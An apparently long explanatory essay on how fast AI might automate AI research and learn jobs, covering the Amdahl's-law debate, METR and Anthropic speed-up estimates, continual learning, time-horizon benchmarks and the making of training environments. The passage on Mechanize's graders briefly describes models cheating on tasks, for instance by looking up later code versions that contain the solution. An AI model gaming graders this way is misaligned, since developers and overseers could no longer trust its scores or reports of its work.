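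The AI 2027 forecasters had already replied that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out, and AI helps only with choosing. The law then limits the speed-up to 2. But if the experiments AI chooses are also three times as informative, researchers need a third as many, and progress could be six times as fast. Newman accepts that improving one activity can make up for slowness in another, but he doubts that better choices can make up for every slow step in a process with so many different ones. He also expects AI to become good at choosing experiments only well after it can carry them out.

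### What the milestone already assumes

Greenblatt answered that Newman had misread the milestone. A SAR does the whole job of the best human researcher, so its weakest necessary skill has to be good enough too. If an AI is incompetent at ten activities that research requires, it isn't yet a SAR. A SAR also works 30 times faster than people, so even if it is no better than they are at those ten activities, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time. When those activities make up 1% of the work, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 times to 3,000 times.

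An AI 2027 author added that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could be worse than people at some activities, if these were few enough and it was close enough to human level at them that it could still do the overall job 30 times faster.

Newman replied that speed helps little when quality matters, because fast AI researchers that chose experiments badly would just run many bad experiments. He is right about AI that is not yet a SAR, and he agreed that his real disagreement was over how long it would take to reach one. Greenblatt argued that once a SAR exists, any objection to very large speed-ups has to rest on computing power. He asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, in a branch of mathematics that needs no computers. He expected progress there to be more than a thousand times faster, and thought that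 any of Newman's arguments that applied to AI research would also apply to this case.

In a follow-up, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to cover only what people with that job title do, and now understood it to cover everything that goes into a better model. He said this broader definition might lengthen his estimate of the time needed to reach the milestones. He still found the largest speed-up multipliers hard to believe but allowed that his intuition might be wrong. He now cared most about how fast AI improves at messy tasks without easily checked results, and whether such speed-ups are possible when computing power, human data and access to experts grow much more slowly.

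Lifland replied that long coding projects are messy too. Finished programs are easy to test, but a project that takes months has few checkable results along the way, and its goals are often vague. An AI that can handle such a project must cope with much of the uncertainty found in less verifiable work, so Lifland expects AI to take over coding not long before it masters vaguer skills. This argument supports the view that AI will progress at a similar pace across skills, but if it is right, coding is also harder to automate than one would expect from how quickly programs can be tested.

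### "Basically everything except vision"

During the exchange Greenblatt remarked that a SAR has to be better than humans at "basically everything except vision". He then softened this, saying it would probably need to compete with the best human experts at basically everything else and be better than them at the central parts of AI research. The definition of a SAR doesn't require this breadth; he was predicting what sort of system could do the job.

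If he is right, superhuman AI research arrives at about the same time as what he called a "superhuman blind remote worker". The single-problem view would then be largely correct about what happens after AI research is automated, because AI would have few skills left to master. But, as Newman concluded, human researchers, helped by weaker AI, would have had to build almost all of its skills before a SAR existed to help them. Part of the long-tail view then becomes a reason to expect the SAR later. A narrower SAR could arrive earlier, but it would leave automated researchers more to build afterwards.

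Greenblatt's exceptions also cover more than they seem to. He wouldn't be greatly surprised if processing video turned out to be harder for AI than almost anything else, in which case AI could surpass AI researchers before it surpasses Patel's video editor. He also set aside niche expertise that a system can acquire only through a lot of interaction with people or the world, which is largely what the long-tail view is about. As with creative writing, he thinks automated researchers could close the gap in vision without excelling at it themselves. In that remark, then, he predicts that few domains will remain when a SAR arrives, but he doesn't estimate how long those few will take.

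Toner and colleagues, in a paper whose title page lists both Newman and Greenblatt, describe another way AI could remain unable to do all of AI research. In their "expanding pie" model, each time AI takes over some activities, further progress requires a new kind of human contribution that AI can't yet make. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it. Newman's arithmetic assumed a fixed list of 200 activities, whereas in this model the list keeps growing. A SAR would by definition be able to do the new activities too, so this is another reason for it to come later.

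They also warn that evidence may not settle the matter in advance. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. When AI takes over a growing share of tasks, optimists see the start of a feedback loop. Sceptics reply that these tasks are the easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

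Some observations would still favour one side over the other. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep moving into new kinds of work, and how often people have to step in when AI does a task. Newman would look at how many AI research activities get at least a modest speed-up, because he could infer little about the rest from an enormous gain in a few. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each company record how its researchers spend their time, how much it spends on computing relative to staff, and how often it lets AI make important decisions. The paper notes that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering.

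### How much of AI research AI does now

AI is strongest at the lower levels of research work. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the longest its tests can measure. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

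Amdahl's law already applies at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. This supports Newman's general point, but it doesn't show that AI is unable to review code. A company could keep human reviewers because it doesn't yet trust AI to do the job, and greater trust could remove the delay quickly.

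The best figures on research judgement also come from Anthropic, which compared the next step a model proposed in research sessions with the one a person had chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. These results suggest that research taste can improve along with other skills. But choosing a good next step is easier than deciding what a team should work on for a year, and Anthropic still considers people better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends.

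Scientists in general also seem to use AI less for ideas than for analysis. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis takes 27.6% of researchers' working time but made up 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses takes 7.1% of their time and made up 2.1% of those sessions. The study covers all sciences, and researchers may come up with ideas themselves because they enjoy it, so it is weak evidence about what AI could do if asked.

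Tests of whole projects are rare. Chan and colleagues report that there is little data even on how well AI can monitor a large training run and fix what goes wrong. Toner and colleagues explain that a realistic test of high-level research would probably need datasets, records of past experiments and the code for training models. Companies keep much of this material private, and a model may have already seen the public material in its training. The quality of the results is also hard to judge.

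In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The September estimate was 26%, as reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic says the share was under 1% in February and that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while nothing else got faster, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Any larger gain would have to come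 from Claude helping with the work that people still lead.

Staff estimates are much higher. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also faults Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

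METR made the best outside estimate of the speed-up, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR used the company's benchmark index and found that progress had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall range was 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with METR's range.

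In informal polls that October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Both figures could be right. If AI made just over half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go about 1.9 times faster. The employees may also have overestimated their speedup, or have had to wait for computing power however fast they worked.

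METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. One of them, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

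Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and McCandlish defended the removal by saying that publishing it could help others go faster. METR also cautioned that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, which would make the acceleration look larger. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so a doubling of its pace is better evidence about the lower-level tasks in AI research than about decisions on large experiments.

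## Learning a job while doing it

The single-problem view requires both automated AI research and long-horizon learning. Long-horizon learning, which researchers often call continual learning, means getting better at an unfamiliar job over days to months from the feedback that comes with doing it. New employees, for example, make mistakes in their first week, hear about them, and by the third month can handle cases that nobody explained to them.

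In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem, so developers could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks this reply overlooks why people are worth employing, which is that they can pick up small skills like this from a colleague's remarks. Labs prepare their slides differently, and the biologist's job keeps requiring other small skills, so building a training pipeline for each one wouldn't be worth the money.

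### What counts as learning a job

An AI can finish a very long task without getting any better at the next one. This point came up in the discussion of Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), which ranks AI systems by the length of task they can do. Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t*. Only the experts have a time limit. A one-minute AGI would beat most experts at answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at giving legal opinions, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. He expected a one-year AGI to beat them at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts. At the time, he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

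One commenter had helped design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The hard part was building up the concepts, which took a month or two of puzzling over the design. After that, the commenter could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser, even if that question had never come up before. Summarising a 10,000-page book would also take a person a month, but the commenter thought AI could do that soon, while a month of original lidar design would need new algorithms.

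Ngo answered that his framework already covers the case, since a month of lidar research is a one-month task and needs a one-month AGI. He agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than one would otherwise guess. His scale includes becoming proficient in a new field as a one-month task, but a system could do well at most month-long tasks and still fail at that one. Another reader objected that gaining expertise, in surgery or higher mathematics for example, takes people more than a year. An AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave people with work.

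An AI system can carry experience forward in several ways. Its context is the text it can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and its own work so far. Models adapt to examples in their context (in-context learning), but they lose the adaptation when the context is cleared. An agent can also write notes to itself and read them at the start of the next session. Notes preserve facts well ("this client wants figures in euros"), but reading a page of notes on cutting dialogue doesn't give an agent an editor's skill. Developers can also change the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They now do this every few months for all users together, so one user's correction doesn't improve the weights by the next day.

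People disagree about how far a system could get without changing its weights. The lidar designer thought knowledge in the weights can do things that knowledge in the context can't, and pointed out that no amount of context would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. A reader who replied to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* thought in-context learning, with a filing system of notes, might eventually work well enough as continual learning.

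The definition used here concerns only whether the work improves, so it doesn't depend on who is right about this. Let *q*(*n*) be the quality of a system's work on fresh cases after it has had feedback on *n* earlier ones. A highly trained system that never learns has a high *q*(0) and stays there. A good learner may start lower, but its *q* rises with *n*, and for long-horizon learning it has to keep rising for weeks or months. More context, better notes and frequent weight updates are all attempts to produce that rise.

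### Why a fast learner would shorten the tail

Developers currently build many skills into a model in advance. Patel describes a supply chain of companies making environments that teach models to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. If no company builds environments for a trade such as podcast editing, models will lag at it. A model that learned fast enough could start that trade with a poor *q*(0) and catch up at work, so training it for the trade in advance would matter much less.

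One defence of building skills in advance is that teaching a model a skill once costs less than having it relearn that skill at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. But he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company, or even to one day, and concludes that no fixed set of skills could automate even a single job.

How far the tail would shrink depends on how much feedback a job provides. If a system needs feedback on *N* cases to overtake the best human, and gets feedback on *f* cases a month, it needs *N*/*f* months. If *k* copies share what they learn, the time falls to *N*/(*kf*), provided that each copy's experience is fully useful to the others. A single AI doing the job of Patel's video editor, on a show with one episode a week, would get comments on 13 episodes in three months. A thousand copies working for a thousand such shows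 would get comments on 13,000, but nearly all the comments would reflect other hosts' tastes. Pooling them would teach the system a lot about editing in general but little about what Patel wants, which it would still have to learn from a handful of episodes.

### From practice environments to a chip factory

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described a plan for training such a learner that stays close to today's methods. The AI would train in environments where what it already knows isn't enough to succeed. It would have to work out what is going on, learn quickly from feedback and manage limited resources, and a mistake could leave it much worse off. With enough of these environments, reinforcement learning would improve its general ability to adapt, because memorised answers wouldn't work in all of them.

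Greenblatt uses the chipmaker TSMC as his example. He expects the system to rely on this skill there and to learn engineering through a scaled-up version of in-context learning, without needing much stored knowledge of the job. He calls this the most prosaic version of the story and says it could go other ways.

He thinks the first signs are already visible, because current models are much better than their predecessors at working out a situation from limited information. He bets that a random sample of the environments used to train Mythos 5 would look very different from the work its users give it, and that the model can do that work because of transfer and a small amount of real-world data. Outsiders can't check this because the training data are private. If he is right, developers already routinely get models to do work unlike their training, and TSMC would require the same thing to a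 greater degree.

The skill of learning a job must generalize to longer periods as well as to new subjects. Ngo pointed out that training a network on long tasks takes more computing power and more real-world time, so developers gather less data. A three-month task allows only four consecutive rounds a year, though many copies can run in parallel. Developers would therefore train mostly on shorter tasks and hope that skill at adapting over hours or days extends to months. One commenter on Ngo's post expected that training mostly on short tasks, with a little on longer ones, would work.

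Greenblatt illustrates models' progress by comparing how well they and people learn a codebase, the source code of a large program. He says that a model like Mythos 5, asked to make a complicated change to a massive codebase, takes well under an hour to gain an understanding that may match a person's after a few weeks, depending on the code. Its understanding then levels off below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and 2025, could perhaps match a person's first day.

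If "a few weeks" means three, models have gone from one working day to about 15, or roughly four doublings. Two years is about 500 working days, another five doublings away. These are one user's impressions, so the arithmetic is only rough. It also measures progress between models, whereas long-horizon learning has to happen while a single model is doing the job. For that kind of learning, the levelling-off matters more than the fast start, because the model's understanding stopped deepening after the first hour or so, while the person with two years' experience kept learning after the third week.

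Greenblatt sees no great obstacle to raising that limit. It is easy to check whether a complicated feature added to a big program works, so developers can train models on that task directly. Models can also have many copies of themselves read different parts of the code and report back, which he says already works pretty well, though not amazingly. He expects models to get better at learning in parallel and merging the results on other tasks too. But code is a favourable case, because nearly everything about a program is in files that the model can open and run. A factory's engineers may know much that nobody has written down, and an AI there would have to ask them or wait for production results.

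### How much practice a job needs

Patel objects that the smart people he knows aren't very effective in fields they don't understand. He thinks a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt asks how long such people have had to learn. He would choose someone good at picking up new fields, give them time to train, practise and talk to people, and expect them to do a pretty good job. He thinks most domains are "fundamentally pretty shallow", so a very smart generalist with a limited set of core skills can get going quickly.

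This answers Patel's original objection, since nobody expects the AI to excel on its first day. But it still requires practice, and Patel replied that he had been arguing for the need for experience. Diplomats can rehearse with colleagues, and an AI could rehearse with other AIs, but neither exercise shows how the actual government would react. Greenblatt's claim is also about getting started and doing a pretty good job, while the long-tail view is about surpassing the best people in a field. Twenty years of experience can still be valuable in a field that people can enter quickly.

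Patel thinks he and Greenblatt disagree about transfer. AI is rapidly getting better at understanding a situation and making progress over long periods in verifiable domains, but Patel doubts that this carries over to persuading a president or making Google much more profitable in a quarter. Greenblatt replies that models have also improved a great deal in fields where work is hard to verify, such as essay writing. He acknowledges that they can still be significantly worse than typical professionals at parts of the job.

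Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises a different difficulty, which would arise before the AI started work. Suppose automated researchers working inside a data centre have designed two continual-learning algorithms. To find out which is better, they need to test them on problems, and Reed doubts that they would have a realistic and varied enough set. He points out that evolution produced human learning by testing it against very diverse problems. His doubt is part of a wider case that AI can become superhuman in most fields only through use in the real economy.

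Researchers do have tasks on which to test a learning algorithm. Patel himself suggested asking an automated researcher to build a model that improves as it plays the same video game repeatedly, which gives a clear score for learning. Forethought's proposed mix of unfamiliar digital tasks would add variety, and its example of the human brain suggests that a learning method can work well on problems unlike those that shaped it. Reed's objection is stronger against the claim that researchers could perfect a learning algorithm before anybody used it. A method tuned to environments with quick, accurate feedback might do badly where feedback is late or misleading, and researchers might not find out until they tried it there.

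Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has, rather than through a single breakthrough. GPT-3 showed striking in-context learning in 2020, and developers have been improving it since. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

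The reader who replied to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* accepted much of this but thought automated research would shorten the wait. The reader argued that models that can't learn continually might still write nearly all the code and analyse experiments well, compressing 5 to 15 years of remaining work into 1 to 3. That implies research going about five times faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was 1.9 times. At that rate, Patel's 5 to 10 years would shrink to about 2.5 to 5, if his figure assumed no speed-up. How soon AI learns on the job therefore depends partly on how soon AI research speeds up, so the single-problem view's two conditions are less independent than they look.

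The same reader suggested that a company's AI systems could learn well as a group even if each copy learned badly. The group would identify missing skills from users' complaints, build training environments for them, and update the model. It might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but 20,000 copies would gather that in a twentieth of the time the person would need to gather theirs. The reader made an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars.

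Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot from their clients and the next thousand to learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. These diminishing returns weaken the case for a runaway leader, but they weaken the single-problem view less. If a million consultants leave almost nothing about consulting unlearned, consulting has no long tail. The single-problem view still has difficulty with work that has few cases, where the extra copies would have nothing to do.

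### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's series of time horizons, the best-known evidence on how AI handles extended work. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating.

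METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *H* the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *H*, *P* is one half. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives (*t*/*H*)^*β* = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/*β*). With *β* = 1, an agent that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time at 4-hour ones. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

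The figures have risen quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper found that the figures had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

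A tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration around 2024. It can't explain the growth since then, because the leading models were already past that range.

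METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the set has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long the very long ones take people. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still concluded that her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, had been much too conservative.

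In November 2026, METR introduced longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They go well beyond the old 16-hour limit, although the human times for the longest tasks are at least partly estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

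### Why task length is a poor measure of learning

METR designs its tasks so that a capable stranger can do them with full instructions and no knowledge of earlier projects or colleagues. It compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor. An agent's six attempts are independent, so it loses anything it learns in one attempt before the next. In the earlier notation, a time horizon gives us information about *q*(0) on tasks of various lengths, but very little about how *q* rises.

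METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that can do such a task when it would take a person a week must be learning about the system during the task. But the length of these tasks explains only part of their difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third.

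Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses how far the tasks are from real work, citing a list of differences that METR itself published. A program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Greenblatt wants training environments with those last two features, scarce resources and penalties for mistakes, so rising time horizons don't show that his approach is working. Witkin's further claim that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers is too strong, because a system that couldn't get through a day's work in a familiar field would hardly be ready to learn an unfamiliar one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found similar growth in other fields, though from very different starting points.

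The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's staff have spent years learning which evaluations work, and the first result fits Patel's view that skill at long coding tasks doesn't give a model this kind of experience. The result doesn't show how quickly a model would improve if the researchers explained what was wrong with its first fifty designs.

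Data from inside AI companies suggest how much people may gain from experience on a job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times higher. Part of the gap may arise because generally skilled programmers set METR's human times, and an expert in the particular area can finish some of its tasks up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures assume staff who know the project, allowing for a tenfold difference in speed would leave AI three or four times worse at real work than the benchmarks imply. That tenfold difference would also roughly measure what people gain by learning a job, an advantage that an AI starting afresh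 on every task can't build up.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Employees have had months of corrections from colleagues, so the models may have lacked experience of Epoch's work as much as general ability. To separate these explanations, Epoch could give a model the same corrections a new employee gets and test it on fresh tasks after three months. Rapid improvement would support Greenblatt's account even if the model's first attempts were poor. If the model still made the same mistakes as in its first week, a longer time horizon on self-contained tasks would be weak evidence that it could learn the job.

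## Domains that developers neglect

Until AI can learn a job well by doing it, its skill at that job depends heavily on whether developers have trained it for the work. They have put enormous effort into programming and almost none into many other kinds of computer-based work. Some fields lag because nobody at an AI lab could tell good work from bad, even with great effort. But many others may lag mainly because developers have built few training tasks, collected little data and run few tests for them. If automated researchers could do this work for all the neglected fields at once, the long tail would be much shorter than AI's present weaknesses suggest.

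### How a field comes to be neglected

Developers start with work that is valuable and easy to score. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI companies and the firms that sell them training environments. They report that mathematics and programming came first and still have the most environments. By January 2026, demand was growing for environments that cover office tasks such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records. The founder of one supplier said that AI companies favour whatever is valuable and quantifiable. Developers are therefore unlikely to focus on a trade whose few customers disagree about what good work looks like.

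Checking can also take too much work. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. By contrast, Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's o1 model, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's rule* that anyone can quickly see whether a website works, though building it may take a team of engineers years.

Records of the work may be scarce as well. Programmers leave their actual work on the internet, because a program is text, while people in most other occupations leave descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, where Claude writes persuasively about strategy but, he says, isn't great at playing. Dominion has exact rules and a clear winner, so a developer could make up for the missing records by having AI play millions of games, but nobody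 has bothered. An insurance adjuster's handling of a disputed claim is harder to reconstruct, since the file may contain the decision but not the phone calls and second thoughts behind it.

Finally, a field may have no benchmark. Researchers compete on benchmarks, and a company that never tests a skill may not notice that its model lacks it. In a separate post, Wei advises benchmark designers to include at least 1,000 examples, report a single score, make the test easy to run and choose a task that AI researchers consider meaningful. He once made a benchmark from microscope images of tissue, which drew about 40 citations but no interest outside medical image analysis. Attention can shift quickly, though. Wei believes many more people became interested in language models for programming after OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot succeeded.

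### From an observed failure to a scored task

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up of about 35 people, built training environments for leading AI developers. It told job applicants that one engineer took each task from first idea to finished product, usually in about a week.

The engineer starts by looking for a specific weakness in current models, which Mechanize found more efficient than trying tasks at random. Mechanize warned new staff that their first ideas would probably be too easy and advised them to make the planned task ten times harder. A good task combines several difficulties. For example, a model might have to question a simulated client at length to find a subtle fault in how a page displays.

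The engineer then writes the grader, which consists of programs that test the result and a rubric that a language model uses to score it. The programs are reliable, but the engineer has to specify very precisely what the model being graded must produce. The language model handles unexpected solutions better but may give the same work different scores, so Mechanize used both.

Checking the grader takes the most time. In one of Mechanize's examples, the instructions told a model to push its work to the main branch of a code repository. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there. The grader checked only the original and gave a score of zero. Models also find ways to cheat, for instance by looking up later versions of the code that contain the solution. The engineer has to read many attempts, repair the grader and try again, waiting each time for the agents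 to finish.

AI already does much of this work. Mechanize's engineers spent most of their time directing coding agents, because "humans writing code is too slow". They still had to judge whether a failure came from a real weakness in the model or from a badly made task.

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. They had heard of $20,000 for especially complex software tasks, but rarely. Office tasks often also need a replica of the software, which costs about $20,000 for a website and perhaps $300,000 for a high-quality copy of Slack, the workplace chat program. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. Mechanize estimated that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power per task during training, so buying cheap, faulty tasks can waste more money than it saves.

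A well-made task can still be useless if it is too hard. Reinforcement learning compares better attempts with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes. If it succeeds with probability *p* and makes *n* independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success and one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *p*^*n*

If a model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 73%. With a success rate of 0.1%, it falls to about 6%. For this reason, several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. In a field where a model almost always fails, developers first have to provide easier tasks or human demonstrations, then move to harder tasks as the model improves.

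To train a model to do the work of Patel's video editor, a developer could start with raw recordings, the host's notes and the published episodes. The model would cut each recording in a replica of the editing software, a program would check that sound and picture matched, and professional editors would compare the result with the published version. A few hundred such tasks would be cheap by an AI company's standards. But a grader that rewarded only resemblance to the published cut would give a better cut a lower score, so this training could produce an editor that is competent but not superhuman.

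### Wei's rule and the case of Tlingit

Wei's "verifier's rule" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
- A checker can judge a solution within seconds.
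- It can judge many solutions at once.
- Its verdict closely tracks the solution's quality.
- It can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones has all five. Google's AlphaEvolve makes progress on such problems by proposing many solutions, scoring them and building on the best.

Wei gives no units for either side of his proportion, so the rule is better read as a tendency than a formula. He cites as part of his evidence that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, but he also says benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Success on popular benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about work that is hard to check. Greenblatt observes that models have improved greatly at essay writing, which suggests that poor verifiability slows progress without stopping it.

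People can also make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for many programs. Someone has to prepare these in advance, which hasn't happened in domains that get little attention. Two fields that would be equally easy to check with such materials can therefore progress at very different rates.

*Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* summarizes a talk Wei gave to Stanford's AI club. He expects AI to improve at a different rate on each task, with no single leap to superintelligence, and to improve fastest on tasks that are digital, easy for people and rich in data. For example, AI already translates well between languages with plenty of text, but improves more slowly on languages with little.

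Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and north-western Canada, is one of the latter. It has few fluent speakers, so a translation service would earn little, developers have little text to train on, and few people can check a translation. A company could pay speakers to translate and correct sentences, but a million automated researchers could not increase the number of speakers. Progress would depend largely on how efficiently an AI learns from data. A gifted linguist can learn a language from a grammar, a dictionary and months of conversation, and an AI that learned as efficiently might need little more. Wei makes an exception to the need for data where a single clear measure of success lets a system generate its own practice, as AlphaZero did, but Tlingit translation has no such measure.

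### Whether developers must buy progress field by field

Forecasters usually credit better algorithms for AI progress that they can't attribute to computing power. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of this progress comes from better data. He notes that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to datasets that are larger and more closely match the skills that developers test. He compares the newer model to a child whose parents have drilled them from birth for one exam.

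Companies now spend billions of dollars on scientists, doctors and other experts who write questions and worked answers. Millidge compares this to expert systems, in which programmers tried to write specialists' reasoning directly into code. He thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow, and probably wouldn't lead suddenly to superintelligence. He bases this mainly on experience in the field and calls his case "theoretically just vibes".

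Patel draws on Millidge and adds in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model a consultant's PowerPoint skills. Because companies teach models such skills anyway, he infers that they expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. A simpler explanation is that good slides bring in money now. Training a model to make them could pay for itself within a year or two, even if a general learner then made that training unnecessary.

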